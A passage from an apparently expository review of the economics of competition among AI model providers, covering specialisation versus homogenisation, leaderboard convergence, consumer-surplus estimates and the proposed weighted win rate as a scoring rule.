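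To see how large the gains might be, Einav and Rosenfeld simulated competition on two US criminal-justice datasets and one census dataset. All providers started with the same classifier, the most accurate they could train, and then took turns retraining. The retraining provider weighted each case by 1/(1 + the number of rivals that already got it right), so cases that no rival got right counted most.

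| Data | Welfare gain with two providers | Welfare gain with six providers |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice, any arrest | 28% | 50% |
| Criminal justice, violent offences | 52% | 64% |
| Census | 17% | 23% |

Individual providers became less accurate as they specialised. In one run with three providers, the one with the largest market share (36%) was correct for fewer than half of all users. It succeeded because 28.5% of users could get a correct answer only from it. Better data again reduced welfare. With two competing providers, every user could find a correct answer when the classifiers used only two features of each case, but only 84% could when they used all the features.

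The measure behind these gains can overstate the benefit to users. If a question can only be answered yes or no, one provider that always says yes and another that always says no give a welfare of 100%, even though a user who doesn't already know the answer gains nothing. Einav and Rosenfeld suggest that users might learn which provider suits them from its reputation or from past results. That is plausible for film recommendations, which people can judge soon afterwards, but less so for a medical question that a person asks once. Einav and Rosenfeld also say that their results rely on providers knowing where rivals succeed, and that real companies may prefer to keep their models private.

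### Users who compete with one another

Users may also want different models because they compete with each other. Raghavan considers people who use AI to produce things for a market, such as advertisements or illustrations, and who earn less if others produce the same thing.

Suppose two people each choose to make one of two products, the first worth 3 and the second worth 2. If both make the same product, they split its value. Without competition, each would always make the first product. In equilibrium, each makes it 80% of the time, because at that rate both products bring in the same expected income. Expected total value is then 3.6, compared with 3.0 if both always made the first product and a maximum of 3.8 if each made it 60% of the time. Raghavan proves more generally that, in his model, more competitors or a larger penalty for duplication lead to more variety, but never to more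 than would be best.

Raghavan had language models play Scattergories, a word game in which players must name, for example, a fish beginning with S. An answer usually scores only if nobody else gives it, but in the main experiments, players who gave the same valid answer shared the point. The players used six small models from 2024 with freely available weights, and could adjust how random a model's answers were. They played 25 rounds with different letters and categories, and a seventh model checked the answers.

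For a player alone, Meta's Llama 3.1 was the best choice, with 92% valid answers, against 68% for Microsoft's Phi 3.5. As more players joined, Phi became the better choice of the two. Given a choice between them, a clear majority of players chose Phi once the game was large enough. Llama's first answer was usually right, but making its output more random mostly added wrong answers, while Phi could produce many different right ones. With enough players, every pair of models ended up sharing the market, even though one of the models did worse than another at every level of competition.

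Raghavan found a similar pattern when four image generators competed to match a target picture of an app icon. The generator that came closest on average didn't take the whole market, and the equilibrium choices served users almost as well as the best possible choices.

These results suggest that a provider can earn money from a model that gets mediocre benchmark scores if its good answers differ from those of other models. They don't show that providers will build such models, because Raghavan took the models as given and only the players made choices. The incentive also applies only to work in which duplication lowers an answer's value. Someone who wants to know how to fix a tap loses nothing if a thousand other people get the same advice.

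### Providers that want to influence the user

In the theories so far, providers and platforms want users' business. A provider might instead care about what users do with its advice. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a doctor who consults several medical AI models, each sponsored by a drug company. Every model favours good treatment but also its sponsor's drugs, so none is a trustworthy adviser alone. They ask whether competition between the models can give the doctor the same results as a perfectly aligned model, whose goals exactly match the doctor's.

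The answer depends on whether the providers' biases cancel out. Let u(a, y) be the user's benefit from taking action a when the true state of the world is y, and let U_i(a, y) be the benefit to provider i, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The market is aligned with the user to within an error ε if there are weights w_i, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

| w_1 U_1(a, y) + … + w_k U_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

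for every action and every state. In words, some weighted average of the providers' interests has to match the user's interests closely, apart from a constant.

Suppose there are ten drug companies, and each gains an extra 0.2 when the doctor prescribes its own drug. On average, every drug then carries the same bonus of 0.02. The constant cancels this bonus, so ε is zero. If some patients need no drug, the average is slightly biased towards prescribing, and ε is 0.01. But if every company gained 0.2 from any prescription, including a rival's, no choice of weights would remove the bias, and ε would be 0.1. Similarly, providers that all charge by the token may share an interest in longer answers, and averaging their interests wouldn't cancel that shared interest.

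Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, the user's benefit is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned provider would give. They assume that a provider could lead the user to the best action by sharing what it knows, and that the user would act the same way whichever provider did so. In equilibrium, no provider would gain by switching to full disclosure, so the switch wouldn't raise the weighted average of the providers' benefits. This average tracks the user's benefit to within ε both before and after the switch. Full disclosure could therefore raise the user's benefit by at most 2ε, so the user was already within 2ε of the aligned outcome.

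In this version, the user consults all the providers. In another, the user tests them all and then deals with only the best one, as a company might when it contracts with a single supplier. A similar guarantee holds in that version, and it doesn't require the assumption that a provider could lead the user to the best action.

Both versions take the providers' knowledge as fixed and assume that sharing it costs nothing. They show how competition can stop providers from slanting or withholding advice, but not that it would lead anyone to pay for a model in a field neglected because of business stealing and uncaptured benefits.

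Collina and colleagues tested how easily a market could meet their condition. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios using 100 rewordings of one prompt, and treated each rewording as a separate provider. A weighted mix of these judgements matched those from the original prompt much better than any single rewording did. In opinion surveys, mixtures of language models' answers also came closer to people's answers than the best single model's did. These tests support the assumption that the errors of different models partly cancel out, but they don't show that companies compete as the theory requires.

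### What personalisation adds

A provider with many users may want different things from each of them. A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), compares providers that can treat each user differently, for example by remembering past conversations, with providers that must offer everyone the same model, as when anyone can download the weights.

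The basic condition is that each provider's interests divide into a separate part for each user, and that the parts concerning any one user can be combined, with no negative weights, to approximately match what that user wants. If this holds and providers can personalise, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as they would with a perfectly aligned provider that knows only what all the providers know. Providers compete separately for each user, so a conflict over one user doesn't affect the advice another gets.

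With a single model for everyone, the same condition isn't enough. A provider may like what one group would do with a piece of information and dislike what another would do with it, but it has to inform both or neither. Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which the providers reveal almost nothing and all users do badly. A guarantee for this case needs the stronger condition that some providers' interests are themselves approximately combinations of the users' interests, again without negative weights. It also needs further assumptions about what providers can communicate. New users can also disrupt a market with a single model for everyone, because a provider may change what it tells everybody to influence the newcomers. With personalisation, existing users keep their guarantee when new users arrive.

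Without competition, personalisation can work against users, since a lone provider can tailor what it reveals to exploit each of them. The paper compares its result to a 1988 finding by the economists Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives that when firms can set a separate price for each customer, competition may force them to cut those prices to cost.

Both conditions were tested on opinion-survey data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. The basic condition held fairly well, and adding models improved the fit, though some groups remained harder to match than others. Errors were about 40% larger under the stronger condition. A single provider was rarely enough to meet it, but adding one or two more helped considerably.

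## Are AI models becoming more alike, and what have users gained from them?

Two models can be alike in level (how good they are overall) or in profile (what they are relatively good at). Suppose one model scores 0.8 on legal questions and 0.4 on coding, and another scores 0.4 and 0.2. Both score twice as high on law as on coding, so they have the same profile, and the second adds nothing for users who always get the best answer. A third model that scored 0.4 on law and 0.8 on coding would have the same level as the first but the opposite profile, and users would gain a lot from having both the first and the third. Evidence from 2024 to 2026 shows the best models moving closer in level, but the evidence on profile is more mixed.

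### A contest over capabilities

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, treat providers as contestants who divide their investment among capabilities such as maths and writing. Each provider i has its own technology, a function F_i that turns its investments x_i into a score for each capability. Its payoff is its expected win rate minus its costs:

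payoff of i = average over rivals j of [ Σ_k w_k σ(F_i(x_i)_k − F_j(x_j)_k) ] − c(total investment by i)

Here w_k is the weight of capability k in the comparisons, and σ turns a lead into a probability of winning, for example by the Bradley-Terry formula.

Raman and colleagues prove that if the returns to investment diminish fast enough, there is an equilibrium in which providers with the same technology build identical models. If their technologies differ slightly, their models also differ slightly, as long as the equilibrium is stable. Without diminishing returns, there may be no equilibrium when voters notice tiny differences, because whichever provider is behind can gain by overtaking the leader.

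Comparative advantage has the opposite effect. In the paper's example, two providers compete on two equally weighted capabilities, say, maths and writing. If provider 1 spends x on maths, its maths score is log(1 + x), but the same spending on writing yields only a quarter as much. Provider 2 has the reverse strengths, and each unit of investment costs 1/18. In equilibrium, provider 1 spends one unit on maths and nothing on writing, while provider 2 does the opposite. Provider 1 then wins two thirds of the maths comparisons and one third of the writing ones. Spending a little more on maths would raise its overall win rate by 1/18 per unit, which just covers the cost. Spending on writing would gain it half as much, which is less than the cost.

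With these numbers, providers specialise fully only if each is at least twice as productive in its strong field as in its weak one. If both were equally productive in both fields, each would spend 1.25 units on each capability and their models would be identical. Users wouldn't necessarily be worse off, since the identical models would score 0.81 on both capabilities, whereas the better specialist in each field scores 0.69. Providers invest more when they are evenly matched because a small improvement then changes more votes. The providers would be worse off, since each would still win half of all comparisons but spend two and a half times as much.

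Raman and colleagues add that a shared scoring rule can lead even dissimilar providers to build similar models. This is clearly true in the extreme case: if the comparisons covered only maths, neither provider would gain anything from improving its model's writing. Their numerical example is less convincing. In it, two supposedly very different technologies lead to almost identical profiles, but one technology is nearly the same as the other with the two types of investment relabelled, so the two providers could have built similar models at similar cost from the start.

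### Rankings and usage since 2024

To see how real providers behave, Raman and colleagues used Arena's rankings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They studied eight categories that were available throughout that period, including coding, maths, creative writing and instruction following. They measured usage by daily traffic on OpenRouter from January 2025 to September 2026.

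The researchers compared profiles by taking each provider's best model and subtracting its overall strength and the average score in each category. The remainder shows where a model does better or worse than expected from its overall strength. On average, two providers' remainders differed about as much as randomly shuffled ones would. The providers could still have a common profile, because subtracting each category's average removes anything they all share.

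The persistence of some differences is better evidence. In 29 of 104 combinations of provider and category, the provider scored either above its expected score in every quarter or below it in every quarter. Cohere's models, for example, were always better at creative writing than their overall level implied. Some providers also had similar strengths. Google and Meta were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations, while OpenAI and Anthropic were relatively strong in following instructions and handling long queries. These differences grew at first but have recently shrunk.

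Providers also tend to catch up where they are weak. Raman and colleagues studied 106 cases in which one of 12 providers replaced its best model. When a provider's gap to its best rival in a category was 10 points larger than otherwise expected, the new model improved by an extra 4.8 points. The relationship was positive for ten of the 12 providers. Chance could produce a similar pattern, since a model that voters happen to underrate will usually have a successor that seems much better. But a test on 116,257 votes suggested that chance accounts for only about one point in ten. The estimate allows for each provider's usual rate of progress in each category, so providers can catch up in this sense and still have lasting differences.

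Pressure from rivals may not be the cause. When Raman and colleagues controlled for the old model's score, a stronger rival didn't predict a better new model. Providers may find it easier to improve what they are bad at. Raman and colleagues also show in theory that diminishing returns can eventually close every gap, but their proof assumes that every kind of investment improves any capability in which a provider trails. That isn't true of the two specialists above, whose spending on one capability doesn't improve the other.

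The clearest change is at the top of the ranking, where more models and providers are now close to the leader.

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model | July 2024 to September 2026 | −53% |
| Gap between the leader and the 20th-ranked model | July 2024 to September 2026 | −61% |
| Gap between the leader and the 50th-ranked model | July 2024 to September 2026 | −66% |
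| Providers within 100 points of the leader | July 2024 to September 2026 | × 2.4 |
| Effective number of models used on OpenRouter | January 2025 to August 2026 | × 2.4 |
| Effective number of providers used on OpenRouter | January 2025 to August 2026 | × 2.7 |

A lead of 100 points on Arena's scale means winning about 64% of comparisons. Part of the narrowing may come from ranking more models, since the tenth best tends to be closer to the best in a longer list even if nobody has caught up.

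The effective number measures how widely usage is spread, and equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. Four providers with equal shares give an effective number of four, but if one has 85% and the others 5% each, the number is about 1.4. Usage might spread because people find different models useful for different tasks, or just as easily because the models are interchangeable and customers pick whichever is cheapest that week. OpenRouter handles only a small part of all AI use, and software chooses the model for some of its traffic.

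### How similar the answers are

Two models can earn the same score on Arena with quite different answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared the answers themselves. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and measured how close the embeddings were on a scale where identical texts score 1.

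The average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues caution that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, since any two answers to the same request share a topic. The 50 most similar answers to a request typically came from about eight different models. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, a DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model both began a sentence with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

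In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) calculated a stricter baseline from the original answers of 43 models. They compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. The median score for these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified an idea. The averages Jiang and colleagues found between models are therefore only slightly higher than the typical score for answers with different ideas.

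Some repetition remains. With settings meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas. When asked for a metaphor about time, models chose a river in about 80% of the new answers Schaeffer and colleagues collected and 90% of the original ones. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a matched set of human answers.

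Studies of the trend reach different conclusions depending on what they measure. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. In a test of naming unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance between different providers' answers (1 minus their similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the requests Jiang and colleagues had used, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, also found that six families of models moved closer together, although each family still formed its own cluster.

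Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* that embeddings miss much of what distinguishes two answers. They found that comparing answers sentence by sentence matched human judgments of shared meaning better than comparing whole-answer embeddings did (a correlation of 0.61 against 0.42). They also tracked five model families from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures covering wording, grammar, layout, tone and meaning. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures, growing on 14 of them. Over the same period, each model's answers became more alike.

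These findings are compatible because the gist of models' answers has converged, while details, wording and layout have stayed different or become more so. A user who wants fresh ideas gains less from a second model if it offers the same gist, but one who wants an explanation in a particular style may gain more.

### Turning votes into dollars

Arena votes involve no prices, so it takes several steps to estimate what better models are worth to users. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, a preliminary draft, starts from 241,768 Arena comparisons made in mid-2024 and between April and July 2025. Each answer has a value V that depends on the model's benchmark scores and on the answer's length, layout, readability and tone. A voter can choose answer A, choose answer B, or call both bad. Leaving ties aside, the probability of a vote for A is

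Pr(A) = exp(V_A) / (1 + exp(V_A) + exp(V_B))

The 1 represents the option of rejecting both answers. The formula resembles Bradley-Terry but adds a zero point, so an answer with a value of zero is as likely to be chosen as both answers are to be rejected. Caoui lets the importance of each feature vary between voters and between prompts, then finds the numbers that best fit the votes.

Voters preferred models with high benchmark scores. On average, they also liked longer answers, bold text, tables and a positive tone, and they disliked hedging. Models moved in the same direction between the two periods. The average answer grew from 563 to 995 tokens, and the number of passages in bold rose from six to 18. Caoui doesn't show that the votes caused these changes.

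People's preferences also depended on the task. Tables made answers more appealing when people wanted information or practical advice, but could put them off in writing tasks. Models with higher coding benchmark scores gave more appealing answers to maths and coding prompts, but less appealing answers to at least half of the prompts about writing, information or casual conversation. If improving a model's coding makes its prose worse, users benefit from having models with different strengths.

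The next step is to calculate user welfare, which Caoui calls consumer surplus. Caoui leaves out prices because most individual users have free accounts. For one prompt, the expected surplus from a set of models is

surplus = ln(Σ exp(V_m)) + a constant

where the sum covers all the models on offer. Caoui averages this over a mix of topics that matches ChatGPT conversations, under two opposite assumptions about how people choose.

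| | Users pick the best model for each prompt | Users stay with one provider |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus in July 2024 (units of V) | 4.60 | 3.38 |
| Surplus in July 2025 (units of V) | 6.35 | 5.21 |
| Increase | 38% | 54% |
| Increase per user per month | $37.40 | $52.90 |
| Share due to model intelligence | 61% | 58% |

The dollar figures are based on a survey by the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, which found that the average US user valued AI models at $98 a month in 2024. Caoui sets the July 2024 surplus at $98 and applies the percentage increase to it.

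That makes the result sensitive to the zero point. The two assumptions give almost the same gain in units of V (1.75 and 1.83), and the percentages differ mainly because the starting values differ. If voters had been more tolerant, so that every answer's value was one unit higher, the 38% increase would have been 31%, or about $31 a month. Caoui also warns that Arena's voters are enthusiasts who may notice improvements that other people would miss, which would make the estimates too high.

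The formula also overstates the benefit of additional models if models often give the same answers, because it counts each model as a fresh chance of a pleasing answer. Doubling the number of equally good models adds ln 2, or about 0.69, even if the new models are near-copies. Under the first assumption, that is worth about $15 a month.

To estimate how much of the gain in surplus came from intelligence, Caoui recalculated the surplus as if all the 2025 models wrote in the average style of the 2024 ones. The gain that remained came from better benchmark scores, other technical improvements and the arrival of more models, so it includes more than intelligence. Assuming users pick the best model for each prompt, the remaining gain was 71% of the total for coding but only 56% for practical advice, where style matters more. Caoui's main estimate counts length as style, although a longer answer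 may be more complete.

### Would a different reward have produced better models?

We can't tell from users' gains since 2024 how much more they could have gained. Caoui compares the models of 2025 with those of 2024, not with the best set that providers could have built. A 38% rise in surplus would be nearly ideal if the best set would have raised it by 40%, but less than half of the possible gain if the best set would have raised it by 80%. The votes would be the same in both cases, because people can't vote on models that nobody built. Caoui also takes the models on offer as given and doesn't account for how providers would respond to a different reward.

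Similarly, the rankings offer no comparison group, because all the providers faced the same public leaderboard at the same time. Models might have converged anyway. Patel and colleagues mention shared training data, common training techniques and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as other possible causes. Raman and colleagues likewise say their results don't establish that evaluation caused the convergence.

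A better test would need a change in rewards that affected only some capabilities. If Arena gave legal questions more weight in its overall ranking, for example, researchers could compare later progress in law with progress in a field whose weight stayed the same. They would also have to check whether providers had moved staff and computing power from that field to law. If providers had, the comparison would exaggerate the improvement, and users might have gained better legal answers but lost progress elsewhere.

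## What happens when providers are rewarded for win rate, and does a weighted win rate help?

Until someone runs such a test, theory is the best guide to how a scoring rule affects what providers build. Donahue and Raghavan work out which models providers would build to maximise their win rate, and find that users would often be better off with more specialised ones. They propose the weighted win rate, which gives a model credit for the quality of its winning answers. This score improves on win rate in most of the cases they study, but works less well when the models already on the market are good.

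### Tasks, noisy choices and two kinds of change

Donahue and Raghavan divide what users want into T equally important tasks, such as law, coding and translation. Each model m gives an answer of value v_m,t on task t, or no answer at all. For each task, a user or a router picks one model, and the probability of picking model m is

p_m,t = exp(v_m,t / β) / Σ_j exp(v_j,t / β)

where the sum covers all the models that answer. This extends the Bradley-Terry formula to any number of models and adds a noise level, β. Suppose one of two answers is better by one point. Users pick it 73% of the time if β is 1 and 55% of the time if β is 5, and they hardly ever miss it if β is close to zero. User welfare is the expected value of the answers they pick, added up over all tasks.

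Providers care only about win rate, which here means the average of p over all tasks, and prices play no part. This applies whether a provider wants a high place on a leaderboard or market share.

A provider can either enter the market with a new model or replace an existing model with a slightly better version. If it enters, it divides a fixed total value V among the tasks as it likes, much as a company might divide a budget for training data. If it replaces a model, it chooses which task to improve. In both cases, a point of value is equally hard to add on every task. Raman and colleagues drop that assumption. In their contest, providers with different technologies can specialise even though they compete for win rate. The results of Donahue and Raghavan therefore apply best to providers that could all build much the same models.

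### Which models serve users best

If users always pick the best answer, the ideal market has an excellent model for every task. If users pick at random, a new model helps only if it is better than the average of the existing ones. Between these extremes, a weak model can still do harm by attracting queries. When a new model joins a task, welfare on that task changes by

p × (v − u)

where p is the probability that users pick the new model, v is the value of its answer, and u is the average value that users were getting before.

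Suppose model A scores 6 on one task and 8 on another, and model B scores 7 and 5. B is worse overall but better at the first task. With a noise level of 1, adding B to the market raises total welfare from 14 to 14.6, because users mostly notice which model is better at each task. With a noise level of 5, adding B lowers welfare to 13.5.

A high total score doesn't guarantee that a new model helps either. In another of the paper's examples, one model scores 8 and 5 on two tasks, a second scores 5 and 8, and the noise level is 2. A newcomer that scores 6 and 8.1 has a higher total than either, yet it slightly lowers welfare. It barely improves on the best existing answer to the second task, and on the first task some users choose its answer, worth 6, over one worth 8. The specialist is still available here, but users sometimes overlook it, whereas in the market that Wei and colleagues describe,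 a strong all-round model harmed users by replacing a specialist.

Even improving an existing model can lower welfare. If one model's answer is worth 5 and the other's 1, users with a noise level of 1 get 4.93 on average. If the weaker answer improves to 4, they get only 4.73, because they now pick it 27% of the time instead of 2%. With two models, the formula implies that a small improvement to the weaker one harms users whenever it wins fewer than about 22% of comparisons on that task.

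Improving a model or adding another can also make users worse off under choice rules other than Bradley-Terry. Donahue and Raghavan prove that this can happen under any continuous rule where a model's chance of being chosen depends only on the values of the answers, and where improving one model never makes users more likely to pick another.

An entrant that wants to help users does best by putting all its value into a single task and declining to answer the others. If V is less than users already get on every task, it should stay out of the market. This follows from the formula p × (v − u), because moving value to a task where it is more likely to be used raises both the chance that users pick the answer and the amount they gain when they do.

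### What an entrant builds to maximise its win rate

Suppose an incumbent scores 5 on each of two tasks, the noise level is 1, and an entrant has 12 points to divide between the tasks. The table compares an even split with full specialisation.

| Entrant's scores | Entrant's win rate | Average user welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 5.73 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 8.48 |

An entrant that wants the highest win rate chooses the even split, although users would gain almost five times as much from the specialist. Once a model wins nearly every comparison on a task, further improvement there barely raises its win rate. Users still benefit from every extra point, but the provider gets a higher win rate by moving those points to a task where its model is losing.

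A weak entrant specialises instead. With 8 points, it would win 27% of comparisons by splitting its points evenly and 48% by putting them all into one task. Concentrating helps because each extra point raises the chance of winning by more than the previous one did, until the win rate reaches 50%. After that, each point adds less. With two tasks and one incumbent, the entrant specialises if it has fewer points than the incumbent's total score, which is 10 in this example.

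With more tasks, the entrant may need a larger margin. If there were three tasks and the incumbent scored 5 on each, an entrant with 16 points would do better with scores of 8, 8 and 0 than with an even split (a win rate of 64% against 58%). Donahue and Raghavan prove that an entrant always aims for the same win rate on every task if

V ≥ 2Tβ × the largest value, over all tasks, of ln Σ_j exp(v_j,t / β)

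With one incumbent, this condition requires the entrant's average score to be at least twice the incumbent's best score. The condition can't be relaxed by more than a factor of two in general, because when the existing values are the same on every task, an entrant with less than half the required total will not equalise its win rates.

The entrant needs the same lead in every area to get the same win rate in every area against one incumbent. If the incumbent scored 6 on law and 4 on coding, an entrant with 12 points to divide between them would build a model that scored 7 and 5. This is homogenisation, since the new model has the incumbent's strengths and weaknesses and is only slightly better at everything.

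### The weighted win rate

Donahue and Raghavan define the weighted win rate of model m on task t as

p_m,t × v_m,t

A model's total score is the sum over all tasks. This score can be compared to revenue, with p as the market share and v as the price. A leaderboard could collect the values by asking users to rate the answer they prefer, for instance from 1 to 10 or with one to five stars.

In the earlier example, if users always pick the best answer, the near-copy wins two thirds of comparisons with answers worth 0.3, so its average weighted win rate is (0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 0.20. The specialist wins only one third, but with answers worth 0.9, so its average is 0.9/3 = 0.30. An entrant rewarded for weighted win rate therefore builds the specialist. If users make mistakes, the near-copy still has the higher unweighted win rate as long as they pick the better of two answers that are 0.1 apart at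 least two thirds of the time.

More generally, an entrant that can divide its value freely gets the highest weighted win rate by putting all of it into one task. Each point of value counts in proportion to the chance that users pick the entrant's answer on that task. If that chance is higher on one task than on another, the entrant gains by moving value to the better task, which also raises its chance of winning there. In the example with 12 points, the specialist's average weighted win rate is 6.0, compared with 4.4 for the even split.

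Donahue and Raghavan prove that weighted win rate leads to strictly higher user welfare than win rate whenever there is more than one task and the entrant is strong enough to meet the condition for equal win rates. The entrant might build either a specialist or an evenly balanced model with the same total value. The specialist benefits users more because they are more likely to pick its good answer than any answer from the balanced model. Its answers on the other tasks are worthless, but users rarely pick them, so they displace fewer of the existing good answers than the balanced model's answers would.

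The weighted win rate can still lead a provider to the wrong speciality. Suppose one incumbent gives an answer worth 5 on law, and five incumbents each give an answer worth 4 on coding. With a noise level of 1, an entrant with 12 points is slightly more likely to be picked on law, where it has only one rival, so it specialises in law. Users would gain about one point more if it specialised in coding, where the existing answers are worse. Donahue and Raghavan prove that users never lose more from this kind of error than the difference between what they already get on the two tasks.

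The score also gives providers no reason to withhold a worthless answer. Such an answer earns the same as no answer, which is nothing, but it can harm users who pick it by mistake. Donahue and Raghavan's welfare theorem accounts for this by assuming that the specialist gives worthless answers on the other tasks.

### Small improvements to an existing model

The analysis of replacement covers only two providers, each making a very small improvement to one task. In the example below, provider A's model scores 6 on law and 5 on coding, provider B's scores 5 on law and 5.5 on coding, and the noise level is 1. Each figure is the rate at which a quantity rises as a provider improves on the task.

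| Improvement | Provider's win rate | Provider's weighted win rate | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A improves law | 0.20 | 1.91 | 0.93 |
| A improves coding | 0.24 | 1.55 | 0.26 |
| B improves law | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| B improves coding | 0.24 | 1.91 | 0.74 |

If the providers want a higher win rate, they both improve coding, because the contest is closest there. Two providers always choose the same task, since one gains exactly what the other loses and they therefore rank the tasks in the same order. Their improvements cancel out in the win rates, but user welfare rises by 0.26 + 0.74 = 1.00 for each point that both of them add.

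Users would prefer A to improve law and B to improve coding, which would raise welfare by 1.67. In this example, each provider helps users most by improving the task it is already better at, because people are more likely to use its answer there. Donahue and Raghavan prove that two providers that cared only about users would rank the tasks in exactly opposite orders.

The weighted win rate produces the better outcome here because A now prefers law and B still prefers coding. But if the two models' win rates are too similar on both tasks, the providers may still choose the same task.

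A weighted win rate can also do worse than win rate. In the paper's counterexample, provider A scores 74.3 on one task and 16.45 on another, and provider B scores 70.4 and 14.34. Under the weighted win rate, A improves the first task and B the second, and welfare rises by 0.96, compared with 1.00 under win rate. B is so far behind on both tasks that any improvement it makes only draws more users away from A's better answers. Donahue and Raghavan prove that this kind of failure happens only when one provider is that far behind on both tasks, which means it wins fewer than about 22% of comparisons on each. This is probably uncommon among leading models, since the 20th-ranked model on Arena won 42% of its comparisons with the first, but an average over all queries can hide much larger gaps on particular tasks.

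### Tests on benchmark scores

To test whether the results hold for the strengths of real models, Donahue and Raghavan used MT-Bench-101, a 2024 benchmark that scores models out of 10 on 13 kinds of conversational task. They treated a model's score as the value of its answer. They left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which beat the other models on most tasks, because there is little to gain from combining models when one is almost always best.

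When choices were accurate, the best team drawn from the top ten models served users better than any single model. As choices became noisier, the best team shrank, until users were better off with the best single model. Max, the router described in Arena's *Introducing Max*, is a commercial example of the first case.

Next, they simulated an entrant with a total of 120 points, an average of 9.2 per task, in a market with the three weakest models and a noise level of 1. To maximise its win rate, the entrant aimed to win 96% of comparisons on every task, as far as the maximum score allowed. The existing models were so poor at mathematical reasoning that the entrant needed a score of only 6.1 to do this, and in general reasoning it needed 7.4. It used the points it saved to compete on tasks where the existing models were stronger.

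Under the weighted win rate, the entrant instead scored 10 on 12 tasks and zero on the remaining one, where the existing models were hardest to beat. The best model for users differed only in declining to answer on that last task. Users gained substantially more from the entrant than from the model built for win rate. A model that scores 10 on 12 of 13 tasks is a specialist only in a loose sense. The more important change is that the provider keeps improving its model at maths even when it is comfortably ahead.

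The third test compared the two measures on every pair of models in the data, based on which task each provider would improve. For some pairs, the weighted win rate led to a larger gain in welfare than win rate did. For the rest, the gain was the same, because the two models weren't specialised enough for the weighting to change the providers' choices.

All three tests use real scores, but they calculate providers' behaviour instead of observing how actual providers respond to the new score. The calculations assume that a provider knows its rivals perfectly and can move points freely between tasks. The entry test also starts with the weakest models, because the theory mainly concerns entrants that are much better than existing models, so it doesn't show how the score would work in a market where the existing models are good.

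### When the existing models are already good

In a harder version of the running example, the incumbent scores 0.6 on all three kinds of query. The near-copy scores 0.65 on law, 0.65 on coding and 0.5 on translation, and the specialist scores 1.0 on law and 0.5 on the other two. Users always pick the better answer, so against the incumbent the near-copy again wins two thirds of comparisons and the specialist wins one third.

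The near-copy's weighted win rate is (0.65 + 0.65)/3 = 0.433, and the specialist's is 1.0/3 = 0.333. The provider therefore builds the near-copy, even though the specialist would add four times as much welfare. The table splits each score into the welfare the model adds and the credit it gets for value users already had.

| Market and entrant | Weighted win rate | Welfare added | Credit for existing value |
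|---|---|---|---|
| Original example, near-copy | 0.200 | 0.067 | 0.133 |
| Original example, specialist | 0.300 | 0.233 | 0.067 |
| Harder example, near-copy | 0.433 | 0.033 | 0.400 |
| Harder example, specialist | 0.333 | 0.133 | 0.200 |

The division follows from the formula for the change in welfare. A model that wins a query with an answer worth v adds only v − u, where u is the value users were already getting, but the weighted win rate counts all of v. Overall, the score overstates the gain by p × u, where p is the win rate. When the existing answers are poor, this term is small and the score tracks welfare well. As they improve, the term grows and the score behaves more like the plain win rate.

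With perfect choice and an incumbent that is equally good at everything, the weighted win rate favours the specialist only if

extra welfare from the specialist > incumbent's score × near-copy's lead in win rate

In the original example, the left side is 0.167 and the right side is 0.067. In the harder example, they are 0.100 and 0.200. If both entrants kept the same leads over the incumbent, the specialist would have the higher score only when the incumbent scored less than 0.3.

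This doesn't contradict the theorem on welfare, which covers entrants that can put unlimited value into one task and whose average score is at least twice the best existing score. If scores can't exceed 1, no entrant can meet that second condition once an existing model scores above 0.5 on any task. The paper extends its results on specialisation to tasks with a maximum score, but not its guarantee that users end up better off than under win rate.

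The failure also depends on users noticing small differences. If their choices are noisy, the near-copy outscores the specialist in the harder example only if users pick an answer that is better by 0.05 at least about four times out of five. Otherwise, the near-copy loses too many of its narrow wins and the specialist scores higher. A more accurate router could therefore lead providers to build a less useful set of models, even though it helps users when the set is fixed.

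Small improvements raise the same problem. If every score in the table above were 10 points higher, the gaps between the models would stay the same, so users would make the same choices and gain just as much from each improvement. But A would now get a slightly higher weighted win rate by improving coding than by improving law, so both providers would work on coding again.

The provider's choice therefore depends heavily on where the scale starts. If a leaderboard subtracted 0.5 from every value in the harder example, the near-copy's weighted win rate would be 0.100 and the specialist's 0.167, so the provider would build the specialist. Ideally, the leaderboard would subtract u on each query. The credit would then be p × (v − u), the model's marginal contribution, but calculating it requires an estimate of u.

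That deduction would also give providers a reason to decline tasks when they have nothing useful to offer, because an answer worse than what users already get would earn negative credit. Donahue and Raghavan consider it an open question how to encourage this, and warn that users could be left with no good answer if several models declined the same task. Credit for marginal contribution reduces that danger, because a useful answer would earn its full value if no other model answered.

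### Can users say how much better an answer is?

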